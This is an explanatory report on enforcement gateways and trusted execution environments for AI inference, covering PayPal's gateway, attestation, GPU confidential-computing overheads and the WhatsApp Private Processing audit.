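# Trusted execution environments and software enforcement gateways for AI inference

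## What do a software enforcement gateway and a trusted execution environment each do?

A software enforcement gateway is a program that requests pass through on their way from users to an AI model, and responses on their way back. It authenticates the sender, chooses where each request goes, checks the content, blocks what its rules forbid and keeps a record. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code it loaded into that region, and someone elsewhere can check the signature remotely.

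Both matter for AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) because inference often happens on somebody else's computer. An engineer can use a gateway without a TEE, use a TEE without a gateway, or put the gateway inside the TEE, and this choice makes a large difference to what outsiders can verify. An *enclave* is one running instance of a TEE. The *host operator* is whoever controls the physical machine and the software outside the enclave.

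### One request through a gateway

PayPal runs a gateway for its own developers and products. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to trace a single request. As of September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and carried roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.

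The request arrives over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and the gateway decrypts it. The caller presents an internal credential, which is a personal token for a developer or an application credential for a business system. The caller never holds a key to an outside vendor's model. The gateway must receive the whole request body before it can decide much, because the body contains the model's name. It then checks whether the caller may use that model. The gateway returns the same error for a model that doesn't exist and one the caller may not use, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing names.

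If the caller may use the model, the gateway fetches the vendor's credential and attaches it to the request. It also enforces rate limits, which cap requests per minute, and budgets, which cap spending per day, week or month. A budget blocks only the models it covers, so a developer who has used up the budget for an expensive model can still use a cheaper one.

Some uses also need a content check. Pattern rules and a detection model inside PayPal's network scan for personal and payment data before anything leaves the company. Such a rule set or classifier is called a guardrail. Depending on the policy, the gateway refuses the request, masks the sensitive passages, or replaces each one with a realistic substitute and restores the original in the response. Masking is cruder than substitution because a model can't apply an age rule if the date is blacked out. PayPal's guardrail misses some sensitive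 data, and Sasidharan and colleagues claim only that it reduces exposure.

The gateway then rewrites the request into the format the vendor expects and forwards it. When the response arrives, the gateway translates it piece by piece, counts the tokens, prices the request and adds the cost to the user's running total. By default, nothing screens the response's content. Screening every piece of a streamed response would add delay, and PayPal's engineers designed the system so that responses wait for an outside check only where a data-protection policy requires it.

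Finally, the gateway writes a log entry with the caller, the model, the token counts and the cost. An earlier version held these records in a queue in memory and silently lost some whenever the queue filled or a client disconnected early. The gateway now writes an entry for every request, including refused and interrupted ones.

A gateway's designers must also decide what happens when part of it fails. PayPal's access and data-protection checks fail closed, so a request isn't sent if a check can't finish. Its metrics fail open, so a monitoring outage doesn't stop traffic. In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests per second, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by 11 milliseconds or less. The benchmark used a simulated model, left out response processing and gave every simulated user the same cached credential, so a real deployment with content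 checks switched on will probably be slower.

### Why the gateway holds plaintext

Almost none of these steps would work on encrypted text, so the gateway has to end the user's TLS connection, read the request, and open a second TLS connection to the model provider. Both connections are encrypted, but the prompt, the response and any passwords they contain are readable in the gateway's memory. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that this makes the gateway a machine-in-the-middle by design, a position an eavesdropper would normally have to work to gain.

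At PayPal, the gateway's operator and its users belong to the same company, so the main worry is a break-in. The gateway brokers credentials for every provider, which Sasidharan and colleagues concede makes it a high-value target. When an outside firm runs the gateway, users also have to worry about a dishonest operator. If a programming assistant executes commands the model sends back, the operator could rewrite one of those commands, or swap a software package's name for a similar one that belongs to a malicious package. It could do this only under chosen conditions, so that an auditor's test requests reveal no tampering. It could also collect passwords without changing anything. According to Xie and colleagues, the client can't tell from outside whether it received the provider's real answer or a substitute.

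A gateway's operator can also cheat customers for commercial gain. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the gateway can pass the request to a cheaper model, hide that it fell back on a second choice, or invent usage figures for the bill, and still return a normal-looking response. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) adds silent truncation, where the gateway drops part of a long conversation before forwarding it.

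### What a TEE does

A TEE has two functions, isolation and attestation.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry body, gives a standard definition of isolation. Unauthorized parties cannot view or alter data in use inside the TEE, or alter the code that runs there. These parties include the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones), system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware.

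The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French state cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains how a trusted execution environment protects data. Data is stored encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, computes on it, and encrypts it again before writing it back. The key stays in hardware, and no software on the machine can access it, whatever its privileges.

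Attestation lets a remote party check what is running inside a trusted execution environment, which isolation alone doesn't allow. The hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration it loaded, and signs it in an attestation report. The remote party then compares that hash with the reference value it expected. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, also uses "attestation" more loosely for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which hardware attestation doesn't provide.

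Isolation has limits even in theory. The host operator can always switch the machine off, and the Confidential Computing Consortium places such attacks on availability outside the threat model. Keeping the code secret is optional. ANSSI notes that the processor must start from an unencrypted program, though that program can then fetch further code in encrypted form. The Consortium says the technology should resist basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the memory bus. But ANSSI notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and concludes that the technology can't protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It still recommends TEEs as an extra layer of protection because they make attacks harder and reduce the amount of software a user must trust.

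Several quite different products go under the name:

- Intel SGX protects part of a single program. The developer splits the program in two, and only the sensitive half goes into the enclave. The trusted half can be small enough to review, but the splitting is laborious, memory-hungry work runs slowly, and support for graphics processors is lacking.
- Confidential virtual machines protect a whole virtual machine, operating system included. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP work this way. Existing software runs unchanged, which explains much of their popularity. The price is a lot more code inside the boundary, some of it often from the cloud provider.
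- AWS Nitro Enclaves are sealed virtual machines that a customer carves out of a machine it already rents from Amazon. Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware enforce the separation, and Amazon signs the attestation, so the customer trusts one company both as landlord and as witness.
- GPU confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with its H100 chips, extends the protection to the graphics processors on which large models run.

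The Secure Enclave in Apple's phones is a separate coprocessor that guards keys and biometric data, and customers can't load a model or a gateway into it. ANSSI notes that "enclave" can also have this second meaning, a physically separate component with its own processor and memory. By contrast, an SGX enclave or a confidential virtual machine shares the host's processor and memory and relies on encryption and access controls to keep the host out.

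### What each one leaves to the other

A gateway decides which requests and responses may pass. A TEE protects and identifies the code that runs, but does not show whether that code is any good. A gateway whose source code included a line that copies every prompt to an advertiser would still run without interference inside an enclave and produce a valid attestation report. As Xie and colleagues write, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". Someone still has to read the source, compile it, and confirm that its measurement matches the one in the report. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce TEE software from its source, notes that this work is beyond most end users, who will have to rely on a skilled minority to do it and publish the results.

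A gateway with excellent rules can also fail if the administrator of the machine it runs on secretly changes them.

Security engineers have had a test for enforcement mechanisms since long before either technology existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some user might be malicious. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of authorized accesses. It has to meet three requirements:

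- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. Today's name for this property is complete mediation. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

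Anderson applied these criteria to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that confinement whenever the operating system was acting on the user's behalf. The operating system contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions. GCOS III failed on both counts, and penetration teams had already broken into it several times.

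The same requirements are why enforcement belongs in something like a gateway. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's criteria to AI agents, argues that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A rule in the model's prompt works only if the model follows it.

A TEE helps a gateway mainly with tamper-proofing. Anderson assumed that the attacker was a user and that the computer was physically secure. An ordinary gateway can meet that standard because its users can't change its code. But its operator can, and when a third party runs the gateway, it also needs protection from the operator. Enclave hardware provides that protection.

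A trusted execution environment does much less for complete mediation. If a department has its own key to the model vendor, its requests bypass the gateway, and the hardware around the gateway doesn't affect them. PayPal addresses this administratively by never giving callers vendor keys, so they can use one only through the gateway.

An enclave only partly reduces the amount of code that must be trusted. It removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base, the set of hardware and software that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, but the code inside the enclave can still be large. PayPal's gateway, with its management and identity services, has about 45,000 lines in one programming language and 7,000 in another, not counting the underlying proxy. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their prototype to 851 lines by leaving authentication, account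 selection and billing outside the enclave. That part relays messages unchanged and contains no content checks. A gateway that filters content must run its filters inside the enclave for the hardware to protect them, and a classifier is much harder to analyse than a relay.

Anderson's requirements don't cover the rules that a gateway enforces. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that a reference monitor takes its policy as an input. A tamper-proof, unavoidable, well-tested gateway will therefore reliably enforce whatever policy it is given, including a bad one.

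### A hospital, a broker, a model owner and a cloud

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes. Its software sends each note to a broker, a firm that resells access to many models. The broker runs a gateway on its own servers that removes the patient's name and forwards the note to a proprietary model. The model's owner runs the model on a machine rented from a cloud company. The hospital, the broker, the model's owner and the cloud company each have reasons to be wary of the others.

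- The hospital fears that the broker, the model owner or a cloud administrator will read the note or keep a copy. It also fears a bad answer that it can't recognise as bad: a summary from a cheaper model than the one it pays for, or one that somebody altered on the way back. And it has only the broker's word that the gateway really removes the names.
- The broker fears the theft of its credentials with the model providers. It worries that hospital staff will send material that gets its accounts closed. If a note leaks, it will want to show that its own code wasn't responsible, and it may have no means of doing so.
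- The model owner fears that the cloud company will copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and hold most of its commercial value. It also worries that the broker will skip safety checks it agreed to run, or use the model's answers to train a competitor.
- The cloud company fears its tenants, whose software might break out of its virtual machine and reach other customers. It would also like an answer to the suspicion that its own administrators look at customers' data.

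An enclave addresses the fears about reading, copying and secretly changing code. A gateway affects what staff send and which checks run. The table is based on the assumptions that the hardware works as its makers specify, the hospital checks the evidence before sending anything, and the code in an enclave passes the note only to its next intended stop.

| In an enclave | Who can still read the note | What the hospital can verify |
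|---|---|---|
| Neither | Broker, cloud company, model owner | Nothing; it relies on contracts and reputation |
| Gateway only | Cloud company, model owner | Which gateway code received the note, but nothing about the machine behind it |
| Model only | Broker | Which code serves the model, if the evidence gets past the broker unaltered, but nothing about the gateway |
| Both | None of the three | Which code ran at both stages, though not whether its rules are good ones |

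## What does a trusted execution environment guarantee when a model runs inside it, and at what cost?

When the hospital sends notes to a model running inside an enclave, the hardware prevents the cloud company from reading them while the model processes them. It also lets the hospital check which program will receive the notes. The hardware does not guarantee that the model's summary will be good. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, the protection reduces throughput (tokens produced per second) by a few percent if engineers have adapted the serving software to it. Without that work, the reduction can be 30 to 40%.

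In theory, homomorphic encryption could protect the prompt and the weights without an enclave, because it lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that its overhead can reach a factor of 10,000 and that even simple image recognition can take minutes. In practice, a large language model's prompt and weights have to be decrypted, and an enclave is a guarded place to do it.

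### Protecting the user's data and protecting the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out a reference design with two aims. The first is to protect the user's data: the prompt, the answer, and anything the service stores or looks up along the way, such as cached prompts and retrieved documents. The user should have, in effect, an encrypted channel that ends at the model. The second is to protect the model's weights and architecture, so that its owner can place it with a cloud company or in a customer's own building without handing over a usable copy.

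A service can use an enclave to protect the model's weights, the user's data, or both, so "our model runs in an enclave" is ambiguous. If the enclave protects only the weights, the provider may decrypt the prompt on an ordinary server before passing it into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement, which leaves the user's data readable to the provider, as one of two options. The user's connection uses TLS either way.

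Protecting the weights matters most for models that could do serious damage if misused. A RAND report on model security, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw on, defines five levels of protection and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which cover attackers up to the most capable states. It recommends an enclave that resists physical attack, generates and stores its own encryption key, and runs audited, signed code. Current products have trouble meeting the requirement for physical resistance because, as ANSSI noted, their makers exclude physical attacks from their security targets.

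### One request, from boot to answer

The reference design works like this when it protects both the data and the weights:

1. The host starts the enclave. The program inside is a generic loader that can run many different models. It contains no weights and no keys, because anyone could extract them from its unencrypted image. Another program, outside the enclave, carries messages in and out.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurement and the public key.
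3. The enclave sends this report to a key management service, which controls the key to the weights. If the service accepts the report (the next section explains how it checks one), it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but can't open it. This is key release.
4. The enclave copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them in protected memory.
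5. The user's software obtains an attestation report too, checks it, and encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key. Everyone between the user and the enclave handles ciphertext.
6. The enclave decrypts the prompt and runs the model, usually on a GPU.
7. It encrypts the answer for the user and returns it by the same route.

The software company Red Hat follows much the same sequence in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025). It packages the weights as an encrypted container image, the usual format for shipping cloud software, so operators can deliver a secret model with their existing tools. The time-consuming preparation happens once. Nvidia notes in its 2026 account of Blackwell that attestation typically happens at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests.

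A badly placed key management service can undo these guarantees even if nobody breaks the hardware. The cloud company's own service is convenient, but the company has access to it. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. If the owner runs the service on its own machine, nobody at the cloud company can edit the policy, but the owner has to build secure key storage and a correct report checker. A service inside the enclave never lets the key out, but some enclaves have no persistent storage to keep the key across restarts.

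The service also has to revoke approval for old software. If engineers replace a loader that has a serious bug but leave its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, wait for it to receive the key, and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Releasing keys to an enclave in debug mode is a similar mistake, because the host can inspect the enclave's memory.

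### Joining the processor and the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or other accelerators, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both, as well as the link between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs.

In the native design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. It could then hold the only key to the prompt and the weights, and the main processor would just pass ciphertext along and need no enclave. In a second design, which Nvidia's products use, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the accelerator and sends it across. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that Nvidia's GPU protection can't operate without a confidential virtual machine.

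The bridged design is for accelerators that lack such features. Either the processor or hypervisor lets only the enclave reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the enclave, including the accelerator. Data then crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight", and they would still want the accelerator to encrypt its memory and have its debugging features disabled.

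Nvidia publishes little about how its trusted execution environment works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between the driver software and an H100 attached to an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. When the machine starts, the driver sends the GPU its firmware, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signatures before running any of it. The driver and a controller on the GPU then agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels, directions and kinds of software.

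The GPU also uses a firewall to limit the host's access. To test its coverage, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read every position in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally inspects the GPU's control registers. With protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value that was neither zero nor an error. With protection on, this fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. Nvidia hasn't published what those fields do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they matter.

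Next, the GPU signs an attestation report on its own firmware and configuration, using a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip during manufacture. Software in the virtual machine compares the report with Nvidia's reference values, and if they match, the virtual machine can use the GPU. Nvidia also runs a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's. Both reports are necessary because a malicious program could feed data to a genuine GPU, and a trustworthy virtual machine could send its secrets to a fake one.

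After that, the virtual machine and the GPU can exchange data, but neither can directly read the other's protected memory. The sender therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory both can access. The receiver copies the data out, checks that it hasn't been changed, and decrypts it. The encryption also uses a counter kept for each channel, so if the host replays an old message, the message fails the check.

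Data inside the H100 is in plaintext, and Chrapek and colleagues point out that the chip doesn't encrypt its attached memory. The firewall keeps the host out of that memory, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who physically probes the package runs a high risk of ruining the chip. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell adds memory encryption, though they had no Blackwell chip to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026) did test one in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their introduction describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but their list of the boundaries that the hardware encrypts omits the memory, so it would be unwise to rely on Blackwell's memory encryption.

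The largest models need several GPUs. Nvidia connects them with a fast direct link called NVLink, but the H100 doesn't protect it. Protected H100s therefore have to exchange data through the host machine's processor, which is much slower. Blackwell encrypts NVLink itself, and Nvidia supports up to eight GPUs in one protected group. For transfers between machines, Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through each machine's processor. A new standard for attaching devices securely should eventually remove this detour, but their test system didn't yet support it.

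### What the hardware guarantees and what it leaves open

The table assumes that prompts stay encrypted until they reach the enclave and that the hardware and firmware have no exploitable flaws.

| Concern | Guaranteed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from the host | Yes | The host handles only ciphertext of prompts, weights and answers |
| Integrity of the loaded code | Yes, at launch | A changed program has a different measurement, so the user or the key service can refuse it |
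| Availability | No | The host operator can stop the enclave or refuse to run it |
| Size and timing of traffic | No | Encryption hides what a message contains, but not when it passes or roughly how long it is |
| Bugs in the served program | No | An attacker who exploits a bug acts from inside the protected region |
| Harmful prompts | No | The enclave runs whatever its program accepts |
| Wrong or unsafe answers | No | A model makes the same mistakes inside an enclave as outside |

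Researchers have found flaws in the hardware. Gu and colleagues cite many published attacks on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. They note that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine has full control of the GPU. A later section covers physical attacks.

Even without such a flaw, a hostile host can follow activity on the H100, because the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's controller but leaves their headers and queue positions readable. By changing the queue positions, the host may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the controller. Transfers of 256 bytes or less took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so timing can reveal something about size. These leaks expose patterns of activity rather than prompts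 or weights. But the software that moves most of the user's data is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects that data.

Network traffic is a more obvious leak. The cloud company in the hospital example can count the requests and see when they arrive. If the service streams its answers, the company can also estimate their length. Padding and delays could hide some of this information, but the application has to add them.

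Descriptions of trusted execution environments tend to give too little attention to bugs in the software running inside them. A confidential virtual machine for AI contains an operating system, a serving program and large libraries such as PyTorch, all of which handle outside data. An attacker might exploit a bug in one of these programs by sending a malformed prompt. The host might also exploit one, because it relays every message the enclave receives from the key service or the internet. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities, availability attacks and network security among the things its design doesn't cover.

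Confidentiality also limits where guardrails can screen for harmful prompts. If the user encrypts a prompt all the way to the enclave, the cloud company can't check it on the way, so any guardrail has to run before the encryption or inside the enclave.

### What protection costs

Most of the public measurements compare the same system with protection on and off.

| Hardware | Model and conditions | Performance lost | Measured by |
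|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Llama2 | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Llama2 | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Llama2 | 12.1–23.8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| HGX B300 server (Blackwell) | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia, on its own product |
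| One B200 (Blackwell) | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34.4–38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 0–6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 2,048-token answers | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |

The 2025 comparison by Chrapek and colleagues is the broadest, because it covers enclaves on ordinary processors as well as a GPU. The team, at ETH Zurich with hardware and support from Intel, ran Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel servers, and the 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 rented from Microsoft. In the basic processor tests, each prompt had 1,024 tokens and each answer had 128. The team measured throughput on batches of six requests and latency on single requests. Across their processor tests, they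 found that the trusted execution environment reduced throughput by under 10% and increased latency by under 20%.

On the processors, much of the overhead comes from encrypting memory. With TDX, running in a virtual machine accounts for another 2 to 5%. Larger batches helped because the processor does more calculation for each piece of data it fetches. With 16-bit numbers, TDX's loss fell from 7–10% to 4–7% as the batch grew to about 512. Spreading a model over two processors slowed it badly, because the link between them encrypts everything and the TDX driver ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX did much worse, with overheads of up to 230%, so Chrapek and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors, and under TDX it took longer than their target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly human reading speed.

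Running a model on protected CPUs is cheaper than on protected GPUs in a narrow range of cases. Using Google Cloud's spot prices, Chrapek and colleagues found that a million tokens from the 7B model cost up to twice as much on a protected H100 as under TDX when requests came one at a time. At a batch size of 128, the costs were equal. Longer prompts shifted the balance faster. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% advantage for TDX into a 10% disadvantage. A hospital with a small model and light traffic might save money by avoiding GPUs, but a busy service with a large model won't.

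Nvidia claims that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their unprotected performance, but some of its own tests showed larger losses. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts and by 2.0 to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts, and the 7.5% drop came at 128 simultaneous requests. Nvidia lists the delay before the first token among its metrics but does not report it in its results table. The test software also included two proposed code changes, so the standard release may perform worse.

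Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, report worse losses of 30 to 40%, which come from how the serving software sends work to the GPU.

A processor gives a GPU work by launching kernels, small programs that each do one part of the calculation. In protected mode, every launch goes through an encrypted command channel. On one B200, a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. The increase of about 12 microseconds is the same however long the kernel runs, so short kernels slow down the most in proportion.

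If a system makes *n* launches to produce one token for every request in the batch, and the unprotected step takes time *T*, the extra 12 microseconds per launch reduce throughput by roughly

*n* × 12 µs / (*T* + *n* × 12 µs).

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving program vLLM made about 185 launches per step, and an unprotected step took 4.51 milliseconds with eight requests in the batch. The formula gives a 33% loss of throughput, which matches the fall they measured, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. If a larger batch lengthened the unprotected step to 15 milliseconds, the same number of launches would reduce throughput by only 13%.

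The formula can underestimate the slowdown. In a stripped-down test program with 181 launches per step, it predicts about 2.2 extra milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds per launch as a minimum, and they measured about 31 with eight GPUs in one protected group.

Launching kernels less often reduces the slowdown. Nvidia's software can record a sequence of kernels as a graph and submit the whole sequence at once, which reduced the slowdown in the test program from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Real serving programs usually split the sequence into several graphs, so some of the slowdown remains.

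Protected mode also reduces throughput by adding waiting time. Normally the processor copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In protected mode the copy has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer, and the unmodified software waits for it. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and throughput from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of this loss. Asad and Grunseid put the remaining loss at under 1%, which is slightly optimistic. It stayed below 1% as they varied the number of simultaneous requests, but across ten combinations of prompt and answer length the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

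With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a slowdown that better software can't remove. It reduced the bandwidth of exchanges among four GPUs by about 10% and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The relative slowdown is smaller for longer answers. When GPUs split each layer of a model among them, they exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt and much less while generating each token, so a long answer spreads the delay from reading the prompt over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts to MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to a few percent for 2,048-token answers. The hospital wants short summaries, so its loss would probably be near the high end of that range.

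Differences of one or two percentage points in these results mean little. Asad and Grunseid tested the same setting in several sessions and got losses of 1.1% and 4.8% from single runs, and 2.8% and 3.6% from medians of five runs. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the median loss to 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each encrypted exchange, and kept 94% of the throughput.

Protection can also slow model loading. In one test, copying data to the GPU was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those rates, 100 gigabytes of weights take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. Protected mode also disables detailed GPU profiling, because profiling could leak the protected data. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take.

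### Which services offer attested inference

The hardware for attested inference is already on sale. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and calls attested inference "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs another two or three years of integration. The rating draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of 22 May 2026, when none of the four offered attested inference through its model API. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves as infrastructure, but a customer who calls a model through Vertex AI or Bedrock gets no attestation report for it. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari attributes the gap to the vendors' product decisions.

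That survey doesn't cover the whole market. It leaves out Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models on the grounds that it would largely repeat what OpenAI offers. But in October 2025, Red Hat referred to Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a service that a major cloud vendor already provided. That passing reference is weak evidence of what a customer can buy a year later. Red Hat was also developing open-source software for attested inference with a project called Tinfoil, but said this work wasn't part of its supported products.

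The survey doesn't cover services built into phones and computers either. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices, and Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. Both companies said at launch that the device verifies the server before sending any personal data. The systems initially ran the companies' own consumer features, so businesses couldn't use them as a general model API.

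A hospital could also assemble the service itself. Chrapek and colleagues report that by 2025 Microsoft and Google both rented out confidential virtual machines with H100s. The hospital could run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on such a machine, with its own loader and its own checks. It would then have no model owner to worry about, but it would have to handle tuning, patching and key management itself.

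## How does remote attestation show which code is running?

Remote attestation gives the hospital a signed hash of the program that an enclave loaded. The hash is useful only if the hospital's software also makes several other checks, and if somebody has linked the hash to source code that people have read. Even then, the hash describes the program only as it was when it started.

### Who does what

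The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical specifications for the internet. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. In one example, close to the hospital's situation, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine unless the machine is known to be in a good state.

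Suppose the model runs in an enclave on the cloud company's machine, and the hospital's software has to check that enclave before sending a note.

| Role | What it does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The enclave that runs the model |
| Relying party | Decides whether to trust the attester | The hospital's software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | A program at the hospital, or somebody else's service |
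| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | AMD or Intel for the processor, Nvidia for the GPU |
| Reference-value provider | Publishes the expected measurements | The model owner for the serving software, Nvidia for the GPU's firmware |

Several relying parties can check the same enclave. The model owner's key service, for instance, checks it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. If the broker's gateway also runs in an enclave, the hospital checks the gateway, and the gateway checks the model's enclave.

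The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the hospital receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the enclave sends the evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to the hospital. It can show the same result to other customers. The hospital can also run the verifier itself. Birkholz and several co-authors, in a 2026 draft listed among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, consider it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this, because the evidence can be complex.

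### The steps, and the attack that each check prevents

The procedure goes like this:

1. The hospital's software generates an unpredictable random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave asks the hardware for an attestation report. It supplies the nonce and a hash of the key that identifies its end of the encrypted connection, and both go into a field that the report reserves for such data.
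3. The hardware adds the measurement, the firmware version and settings such as the debug flag, and signs the whole report. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the measurement is a hash of the memory pages that hold the virtual machine's image, along with some data about those pages.
4. The hospital's software checks the certificate chain, the debug flag, the measurement, the nonce and the key hash.
5. If every check passes, the software sends the note over that connection. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

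WhatsApp provides good evidence of what happens when a client skips a check. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises users' messages on AMD confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, so that Meta can't read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

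The client checks the certificate chain to confirm that the report's signature traces back to the chip maker. If it skips this check, an attacker doesn't need an enclave, because any program can write a document that contains the right measurement. The client should also reject old firmware, since researchers have extracted keys from earlier versions of AMD's firmware. WhatsApp's client checked the firmware version, but it used the number in the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify. Meta now takes the number from AMD's certificate for the signing key. AMD's chips derive that key from the firmware version and a secret fused into the chip, so the key identifies the version that signed the report.

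The debug flag shows whether an enclave is running in debug mode, which lets the host inspect its memory. Developers need this mode for testing, but a client that accepts it in live use will send the note to an enclave that the host can read, even though the hardware is genuine. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, an enclave in debug mode reports a measurement of all zeros. The client that Xie and colleagues built for their prototype rejects both debug flags and zeroed measurements.

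Comparing the measurement with the reference value stops the cloud company from substituting other code. A modified program that saved a copy of every note would run in a genuine enclave and get a properly signed report, but its hash would differ.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Before the audit, WhatsApp's reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity. Meta now puts a random value from the client's side of the TLS connection into each report.

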